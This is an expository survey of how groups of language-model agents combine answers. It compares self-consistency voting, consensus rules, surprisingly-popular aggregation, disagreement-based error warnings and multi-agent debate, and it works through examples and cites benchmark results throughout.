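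Self-consistency, the 2022 method of voting over repeated runs of one model, has nonetheless been successful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it added 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 11.0 on SVAMP, two sets of mathematical word problems. Google later used a vote of 32 samples to report a record MMLU score for its Gemini Ultra model. Word problems suit the method because wrong answers can scatter over many numbers, so the right one can win with well under half of the votes. In an approve-or-reject decision, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the right one needs more than half.

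Later work has found much smaller gains on other tasks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* studied four approve-or-reject tasks, including code review. Repeated runs of one model had almost identical errors, with a median correlation of 1.00 between their hidden scores. Taking a majority vote across three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling on five benchmarks where no outside check could confirm an answer. They found no consistent gain, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample.

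Votes from other models can help when more votes from the same model do not. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers from one large Qwen model and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement across different models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. A designer with a fixed budget should probably stop sampling one model early and use the rest of the budget on models whose errors differ.

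### Voting compared with consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of decision rules. Three agents, built on the same Llama 3 model but with different expert personas, discussed each question. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed solutions. The four voting rules were one vote each, ranked votes, points that each agent could divide among the solutions, and approval of as many solutions as an agent liked. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed.

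The table gives the average score for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting, and the score of a single agent that reasoned step by step. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1.

| Task | 8B model: single / voting / consensus | 70B model: single / voting / consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 / 51.7 / 54.0 | 75.5 / 73.8 / 72.7 |
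| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 / 31.1 / 36.0 | 60.8 / 54.6 / 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.9 / 29.7 / 31.0 | 45.9 / 44.6 / 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a passage) | 53.8 / 56.7 / 43.6 | 68.0 / 69.9 / 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several reasoning steps) | 55.5 / 58.6 / 58.4 | 78.2 / 80.5 / 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 / 54.8 / 28.4 | 66.8 / 59.6 / 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points on average with the smaller model, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points. The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks is thin. At least half of the 13.2 points comes from MuSR, where the smaller model often failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. The larger model did not have this problem, and the gap disappeared. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus were almost level. Voting kept its advantage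 with both models only on SQuAD 2.0. With the smaller model, that advantage came from questions the passage could answer, while consensus did better on questions it could not.

The voting groups talked for 3.38 rounds on average and the consensus groups for 1.42, so some of the differences between the rules may come from the length of the discussion. Approval voting did badly because the agents tended to approve almost everything. With the smaller model, 59% of the MMLU discussions reached the final round without a winner.

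### Recovering a correct minority

All of these rules can discard a minority that is right. An arbiter can look for such a minority by reading the agents' reasoning, and *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method that doesn't require the voters' reasoning. Each voter gives an answer and also predicts how the others will vote. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share of the vote most exceeds its predicted share.

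Suppose the three agents that approve the shop's change expect 90% of the panel to approve. The two that reject it have read the checkout code and know that few agents open that file, so they expect 80% to approve. The average prediction is 86% for approval and 14% for rejection. The actual shares are 60% and 40%, so rejection wins because its share is larger than predicted. The rule works when those who know the right answer also know the common mistake, and those who make the mistake don't realise there is another view.

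It is doubtful that language models meet this condition. Ai and colleagues estimated their models' predictions from how often each model's answers had matched the others' across many questions, rather than asking the models for them. They proved that under their assumptions the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a plain vote does. They also tested the rule on 16 sets of four models. It beat the plain vote in none of the sets on MMLU, in four on the health-message task, and in 15 on UltraFeedback, where the models judged which of two replies was better. The estimated predictions could not show that a particular question was misleading, so the tests left out much of what makes the rule work for people.

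*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested the rule and several related ones on 871 code-review items, with four models as the voters. All were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, and a smaller test on general questions showed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that the models share training data, so when they all have the same blind spot, there is no informed minority to recover. However, all the rules improved calibration, meaning that the stated confidence came closer to the actual rate of correct answers.

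## Reading disagreement as a warning of error

After a rule picks an answer, the votes can help the designer judge how far to trust it. This idea is older than language models. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which trains several models on the same labelled examples and asks a person to label new examples on which the models disagree. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles, a method that trains several neural networks from different random starting points and treats a wide spread in their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Both methods rely on the reasoning that models trained on the same data will disagree where the data did not settle the answer.

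### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the dissenting share, the fraction of votes for any answer other than the winner. Vote entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of votes for answer i. The margin is the winner's share minus the runner-up's. In the shop's three-to-two split, the dissenting share is 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits and the margin is 0.2.

These measures always rank cases in the same order when there are two possible answers, but can rank them differently when there are more. The table shows how five agents might split on a four-option question. The values in the last column hold if the agents are independent, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

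| Votes | Dissenting share | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Chance that the leading answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 99.6% |
| 3–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.37 | 0.4 | 95.8% |
| 3–2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 87.1% |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.92 | 0.2 | 70.0% |

The dissenting share is the same for a 3–1–1 split and a 3–2 split. Entropy puts them in the wrong order, because it is higher when dissent is scattered than when it backs a single rival answer. The margin is the same for 3–2 and 2–1–1–1, although the leading answer is much more likely to be correct in the 3–2 split. If the agents shared errors, the percentages would change and the order might too, so a designer who has scored cases should test the measures on them instead of choosing one on principle.

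All of these measures need at least two complete answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper one called cross-model perplexity. One model writes an answer. A second model reads the question and the answer, and the software records the probability that the second model gave to each token as it came. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gave token t the probability pₜ, then

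cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model assigns to the tokens. Suppose one of the shop's agents gives a three-token reason for approving the change, and a second model assigns those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the second model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity close to 1 means the second model would probably have written the same thing. Reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one, since the model can process all the tokens at once.

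Perplexity also depends on wording. The second model may assign low probabilities to an answer's tokens just because it would have worded the same answer differently. Gorbett and Jana define a companion measure, cross-model entropy, which averages the second model's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token came next. They found it less sensitive to phrasing.

### Scoring the warning

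Researchers usually evaluate a warning signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A signal no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose the shop looks back at five verdicts. The panel was wrong on two of them, with dissenting shares of 0.4 and 0.2, and right on three, with shares of 0.2, 0 and 0. Pairing each wrong verdict with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong verdict had more dissent in five pairs and tied in the sixth, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

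AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks wrong answers above right ones, so a signal with a good score can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. For example, a signal that flags 70% of wrong answers and 5.6% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.82. If 10% of all answers are wrong, 58% of the flagged answers are errors, but if 1% are wrong, only 11% of the flagged answers are.

### What agreement between two models is worth

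Those flag rates come from a simple case in which two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. The designer uses the first model's answer and checks whether the second agrees. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of questions. If they then choose at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of those questions.

Now suppose that both agents are wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, which is the average rate that Kim and colleagues found on Helm's four-option questions.

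| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.7% | 2% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.3% | 3% |
| **Agreed answers that are wrong** | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| **First model's errors that disagreement exposes** | 97% | 70% |
| **Disagreements in which the first model is wrong** | 52% | 58% |

The first model is wrong in a little over half of disagreements whether or not the models share errors, compared with 10% of all questions, so a disagreement is always worth attention. Shared errors make agreement much less reliable, though. The error rate among agreed answers rises from 0.4% to 3.4%, and nearly a third of the first model's errors produce no disagreement.

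An agreed answer is still about a third as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. That advantage shrinks as the overlap between the models' errors grows, and it disappears if the second model is a copy of the first, because the two then always agree and 10% of their agreed answers are wrong. A designer cannot tell how large the overlap is from the disagreement rate alone. Here the two models disagree on 19% of questions when their errors are independent and 12% when they share errors, and a designer could easily mistake the lower rate for a sign that the answers are more reliable.

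### Agreement within one model

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) gives some of the clearest figures on error rates by level of agreement. A language model represents a question internally as a long list of numbers before it writes anything. Jerge and Evans added small random amounts to these numbers to produce five lines of reasoning for each question, then counted how many ended in the same answer. They tested five open models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematical word problems and on MMLU.

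The error rate was typically between 40% and 70% when only two or three of the five paths agreed, and generally below 15% when all five did. On GSM8K, no model scored above 75% by answering once, but every model was right on more than 90% of its unanimous answers. However, the paths were unanimous on only 31% to 53% of the problems.

For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62.0% when it answered each problem once. Its paths were unanimous on 31.4% of the problems, and it scored 95.2% on those. It was therefore unanimous and wrong on about 1.5% of all problems, compared with the 38% that it got wrong when it answered once. Where the paths split, the figures imply that its single answer was right nearly half the time, so a split was a good reason to check the answer but a poor reason to assume that it was wrong.

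Word problems favour this method, as they do self-consistency, and it cannot expose a misconception that all five paths share.

### Catching confident errors with a second model

When one model has learned something false, a different model may have learned the right answer or a different wrong one. Their answers will then differ, even though each model answers consistently.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this for answers in free text, using a score for how similar two answers are in meaning:

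self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 with one another but only 0.40 with those of other models, its self-disagreement is 0.05 and the total is 0.60. Sampling only that model would miss the difference of 0.55.

The comparison of the two measures covered ten tasks and used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Each measure used ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Total disagreement had the higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three tasks where it helped most. Adding disagreement between models helped most when the model seemed most confident. Among the 5% of cases with the least self-disagreement, the other models'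 answers differed significantly more from wrong answers than from right ones.

The order in which a designer runs the checks matters. A proposal by Xue and others, which Hamidieh and colleagues cite, saves money by calling a second model only when the first model's own samples disagree moderately. That rule skips the cases in which the first model is consistently wrong.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither model is recent, and 0.58 is a weak signal. The practical benefit can be smaller than the change in AUROC suggests. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, total disagreement had one of its largest gains in AUROC. But when the system withheld the 20% of answers with the highest warning scores, the accuracy of the rest was only three percentage points higher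 than with self-disagreement alone (69.2% versus 66.2%).

The cross-model part of the signal worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right. It did worst where different models succeeded on different questions, as in summarising news articles, which also allows many good answers. Agents that know different things raise best-of-set accuracy, but they also disagree with an agent that is right, which makes their disagreement a less reliable warning of error. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares tasks, not panels, but a designer who wants a warning should probably not choose the same agents as one who wants the highest score.

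Gorbett and Jana compared cross-model perplexity with a model's uncertainty about its own words, measured by entropy, using seven small open models. On MMLU, the average AUROC was 0.727 for cross-model perplexity and 0.595 for entropy. The gap was largest for OLMo 7B. Its own entropy scored 0.503, no better than chance, while the perplexity that Qwen 7B assigned to its answers scored 0.896.

Qwen was also the better model in that pair, with 72% accuracy against 56%, and in every pair tested the checking model was at least as accurate as the one it checked. Some of the signal may therefore come from the checking model being more accurate, in which case a designer could use its answer directly. The MMLU results are evidence against this, because the AUROC had no clear relation to the gap in accuracy between the two models. But on TriviaQA with a passage to read, the measure worked better when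 the checking model was much stronger.

A more reliable test is to have the second model write its own answer and check whether the two match. Among model pairs with a clear accuracy gap, this comparison beat cross-model perplexity on all four benchmarks. The difference was tiny on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) but large on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.623), where the second model had to work through the problem to find the mistake. Asking the second model whether the first was correct scored only 0.518 on MMLU. Perplexity makes most sense as a low-compute first filter for short answers.

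Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, examined where in an answer a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model disagreed with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family on mathematics problems. Most of the disagreement came from a small share of the tokens, and the largest differences clustered in the first fifth of the answer, often where the small model was choosing its approach. The average disagreement over the 100 tokens where it was highest predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.773 on one benchmark and 0.851 on GSM8K, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for the small model's own uncertainty. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the small model was already uncertain at many of the same points.

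A second model doesn't help detect errors when it has the same gaps as the first. Gorbett and Jana report one such case, in which Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and the two models were almost equally accurate. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, which means it ranked right answers as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Replacing Mistral's entropy with cross-model perplexity would have removed a good warning of error.

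### When the error is stable

The agents may also lack a fact that the question gives them no reason to look for. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies documents that give a familiar word a special meaning and state it in only one place. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, so a duty to report misuse of the Trademarks did not cover a similar name that was not listed. A model that reads the clause without the definition has no sign that the word has a special meaning.

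In one study, researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on the definitions, and withheld the definitions from the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first try. When they sampled it ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229 (41%). On the 456 questions used to test warning signals, disagreement across the ten samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.616, which fell to 0.557 on common words with a new meaning. The model's stated confidence scored 0.463 on those words, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

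Comparing the two models' answers would not have given a reliable warning either. DeepSeek also failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. The error rates imply that Astra alone got roughly 18 questions wrong and DeepSeek alone got roughly 65 wrong. If Astra were the model in use, most disagreements in which one model was right would therefore be false alarms. Most of Astra's errors would go unflagged unless DeepSeek chose a different wrong option.

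Providing the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. Asking it to write its own definition before answering raised accuracy only to 71%. If the shop's manual defines "price" in an unusual way and none of the five agents has the manual, the remedy is to give it to them, but five matching approvals would not reveal that it is missing.

These questions were designed to be a hard case. Models drafted both the questions and the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 of the invented-vocabulary questions and agreed with the key on 18. The sampled answers contained only a choice, and written reasoning might have revealed more doubt. Wu and Xiao do not estimate how often missing definitions cause errors in ordinary use.

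### Disagreement without error

Agents can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, even when none of them has made a mistake. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" One agent may answer "anagram" and another "dyslexia", and a warning system that treats variety as a sign of error will flag the case. Another question in the paper asks how many levels Pac-Man has, which could mean all 256 or only the 21 before the difficulty levels off. A predictor based on the variety of sampled answers put the chance of error at 73.8%.

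Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether any valid answer will do. "Anagram" is correct on a benchmark that accepts every valid answer, but not for a person who meant the learning disability. In the shop, a verdict that is correct for the wrong meaning of "safe" could still release a faulty change, so the flag would be useful there.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, almost never asking for clarification. Measures of uncertainty were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models got wrong.

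It is hard to tell from the tally alone which problem is present. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions from the pattern of a model's sampled answers, using measures such as the number of distinct answers, their entropy and the gap between the top two. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, none of these measures did much better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.54. A classifier they trained for the purpose reached 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

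Even this imperfect classifier improved the prediction of errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted them by the estimated chance that the question was ambiguous. They scored the result by how well it chose which answers to withhold, with 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. When the predictor used the entropy of one model's sampled answers, the score rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. When it combined six measures of uncertainty, the AmbigQA score rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

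These gains may not come from ambiguity alone. The true labels should have helped more than the classifier's estimates, but they helped less, giving scores of 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have picked up signs of general difficulty, which would help predict errors whether or not a question was ambiguous. For these two datasets, the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

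A more direct approach examines the question instead of the answers. The equation given earlier, from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, needs answers to every clarified version of a question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that these answers are an unreliable sign of ambiguity. A model that knows little about a subject may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two rewordings of one reading differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

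Their alternative measures how ambiguous the question is, without generating any answers. A model writes clarified versions of the question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose it produces four versions of "Is this change safe?" Two ask whether the site will stay up, one asks whether product pages will show current prices, and one asks whether checkout will charge current prices. The groups contain one half, one quarter and one quarter of the versions, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Without grouping, it would be 2 bits, because two wordings of the same question would count as separate readings. A model can also estimate how likely each reading is, so that a far-fetched one counts less than an obvious one.

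This approach detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.609 for methods that compare answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The saving is more impressive than the accuracy, since an AUROC of 0.633 is too low to reliably separate ambiguous cases from genuine errors.

A method that considers only the readings of a question, and ignores the answers, can also raise a needless alarm for some decisions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" has several readings, because one can measure to the roof or to the tip, but they may all lead to the same building. Nahum and colleagues count this as real ambiguity that could matter later in a conversation. It may not matter for a single approve-or-reject verdict. If the shop's change is unsafe under every reading of "safe", the agents can reject it without settling which one the engineer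 meant.

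## Letting the agents discuss before they answer

In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's reasons before their votes are counted, so an agent that has found the stored-price fault in the shop's checkout can show it to the others.

First, every agent answers the question alone. The software then shows each agent other agents' answers, usually with their reasoning. An agent may see all the other answers or, to reduce how much it reads, only those of a few neighbours. In a centralised layout, one agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one. The agents then revise or repeat their answers, usually all at once. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the agents agree, the software counts the final answers.

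*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent put the total at 225 gems, and another correctly put it at 595. After reading the other's working, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. One round later it accepted 595.

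Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They compared this with a single answer, with a single agent that criticised and revised its own answer, and on some tasks with a vote. The scores are percentages of correct answers on 100 questions per task.

| Task | One agent | One agent, self-revised | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
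| GSM8K (word problems) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |

They claimed that debate improves both reasoning and factual accuracy, and that adding agents or rounds helps, up to about four rounds on arithmetic. However, debate beat voting on GSM8K by four problems, which is within the margin of error. They did not test voting on the factual tasks because the responses were hard to compare, although MMLU answers are single letters and easy to count.

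Liang and others published another version the same year, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Liang's group gave the agents personalities to help them explore more of the possible answers, according to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) credits the method with improving machine translation.

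### Discussion compared with an immediate vote

When agents debate and then vote, the vote alone could explain their success. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after discussion. They tested five agents, all built on the same small model, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless. They tried nine kinds of debate, combining three layouts with two, three or five rounds. The table gives the average accuracy.

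| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Best debate variant | 0.7377 | 0.6990 |
| Vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

Voting scored higher than the best of nine debate variants with both models. With Qwen, the whole gap comes from the arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and the best variant overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that variant averaged 73.4% and voting averaged 73.2%. The Llama results are stronger evidence for voting, because it still leads by about two percentage points without the arithmetic questions. Smaller tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with GPT-4 mostly ended in near-ties.

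Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why debate did better in earlier work. The software that looks for the final answer in each agent's text can fail to read a correct answer and mark it wrong. When they scored GSM8K with the answer-reading method from Du and colleagues' work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of debate's apparent benefit may therefore have come from agents putting their answers in a more readable format after seeing other answers.

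### Why discussion may leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer, and gives that answer with the same probability. In each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own.

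Suppose all five of the shop's agents start with those counts, and the right answer is to reject the change. On average, three of the five will answer "reject". If exactly three do, each agent's counts become six for rejection and four for approval, and its belief stays at 0.6. If all five do, the counts become eight and two, and the belief rises to 0.8. The table shows every possible result of the round.

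| Agents that say "reject" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.8% | 25.9% | 34.6% | 23.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| New belief in "reject" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of exactly 0.6. Any one discussion may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected belief doesn't change. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, including itself. This condition holds when identical agents all see one another, but may fail when each sees only some of the others.

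Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In this example, the majority is right 68.3% of the time if the agents vote immediately and 66.7% if they vote after one round of discussion. The agents' errors are independent before the round, but afterwards all five have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

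To test the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. This holds for most of the benchmarks, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The figures also appear to start after the first exchange, which would leave out the largest change. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the five agents averaged only 54.0% in the first recorded round. On GSM8K the corresponding figures are 87.1% and 77.4%. Drops this large would not be expected under a martingale. Each answer was limited to 512 tokens, so some agents may have run out of room while discussing the others' work.

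### Agents that can judge an argument

The counting model also leaves out the main reason for holding a discussion, which is that agents can check each other's claims. An agent that reads "checkout charges the stored price" can open the checkout code and see whether this is true. If it is, that one objection should outweigh four approvals from agents that didn't read that code.

Several papers add this ability to the model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each agent make a private critique after reading the others, and shows that the average belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer more than the agent already did. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has agents report their confidence, and finds that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence tracks correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026)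 cites a proof by Hu and others that discussion can beat a majority vote under different assumptions.

According to *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checking the arguments raises an agent's belief in the right answer only if the share of new evidence supporting that answer exceeds the agent's existing belief in it. Suppose each of the shop's agents also checks the arguments and adds five more counts based on what it finds. If four of the five support the right answer, the average belief in it rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If three do, it stays at 0.60, and if two do, it falls to 0.53. The same checking could therefore help a weak agent and make a strong one worse.

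Discussion may have helped in one of Choi and colleagues' own experiments. They gave the agents different personas, including a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, and asked them professional medicine questions. The best debate variant scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of only five questions out of 272. They suggest that suitable personas may help. But all nine debate variants had also beaten the vote on these questions when the Qwen agents had no personas, while the vote beat all nine with Llama. The advantage may have more to do with how Qwen handles medical questions than with the personas.

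They also tried protecting good answers during the discussion. In one variant, an agent whose answer matched the majority kept it. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise wrote a new one. With five rounds and every agent seeing all the others, these rules raised Qwen's average from 0.708 to 0.752 and 0.758 respectively. Both scores are still below the 0.769 from voting without discussion, so the rules seem to have made discussion less harmful but not useful.

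A third variant locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and scored 0.829. Locking in correct answers requires the answer key, so nobody could use this variant in practice. Its score also overstates what better judgement could achieve, because an agent guessing at random between two options gets another chance every round, and the variant keeps its first correct guess.

### How discussion loses right answers

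Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered 100 questions per benchmark, discussed them for two rounds and then voted, and the experiment was run five times. The vote after discussion was less accurate than the vote before it in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the other changes were small enough to be noise, but the consistent drop on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be.

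More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This tendency to give way to the group is called conformity. It isn't always a mistake, since an agent that disagrees with two equally good agents is probably wrong. But when a lone agent is right, a vote won't select its answer, and discussion won't help if that agent gives way.

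Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce how often agents switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they did so more often. Du and colleagues, who described their agents as relatively "agreeable", had more success with debate instructions that encouraged the agents to stand by their own answers. These instructions led to longer debates and better final answers.

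An agent can lose the most accuracy by agreeing with its partner when it is much better than that partner. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in answers written by GPT-4. Because the models tended to miss different errors, a perfect way of combining their verdicts would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's mistakes. When the instructions encouraged the models to reach consensus, the pair performed at about the average of its two members, and the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree with the weaker one.

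The order in which an agent reads the other answers also affects accuracy. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only their order. Ten agents answered and then had one round of discussion. On logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 41.2% with a fixed order and 64.0% when the agents with right answers came last.

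In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took three questions and, for each, started with 40 agents that gave one answer, then added agents after them that gave the other. About 20 later agents were enough to shift the outcome by 50%. The later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong.

Putting the right answers last requires knowing which they are, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that puts the most common answer last. Across nine models and three tasks, it scored between 0 and 9.6 percentage points higher than a fixed order. On the logic puzzles with the small Qwen model, it reached 50.0%, but self-consistency, which votes over repeated runs without discussion, reached 54.0%. The rule gives more influence to the answer that is already most common, so it is unlikely to help a correct minority. A designer who wants to treat every answer equally could shuffle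 the order separately for each agent. In these experiments, random order was about as accurate as a fixed one, and it keeps any one agent's answer from always coming last.

Most of this evidence on conformity comes from small or older models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied newer ones, including three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions about political and social issues. In every arrangement, the models ended with their initial choice in at least 92% of comparisons.

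The models' expressions of agreement changed much more than their answers. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous argument in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. A consensus rule that stops the discussion when the agents say they agree could therefore stop it early just because they were told to be friendly. It is safer to record each agent's answer in every round and count the answers.

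Qian's study used opinion questions, which have no right answer, so it does not show that newer models have stopped abandoning right answers. A model may change its answer less readily on an opinion question than on a calculation. If newer models change their answers just as rarely on factual questions, discussion would do less harm but also correct fewer mistakes.

### Which tasks gain from discussion

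Zhao and colleagues divide questions into three groups according to the agents' first answers. The vote may already be right, the right answer may be present but lose the vote, or no agent may have it. The gain from discussion is then

(share where the right answer loses the vote × rate of recovery) + (share where no agent has it × rate of discovery) − (share where the vote is right × rate of loss)

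Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions. On another 15%, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the remaining 15% no agent has it. If discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted right answers, finds the right answer to 5% of the questions where no agent had it, and spoils 5% of the answers the vote got right, accuracy rises by 3.25 percentage points. If it spoils 10% instead, accuracy falls by 0.25 points. When the vote is usually right, there are more right answers to spoil than errors to fix, so discussion has to fix a much larger share of the errors than it spoils of the right answers.

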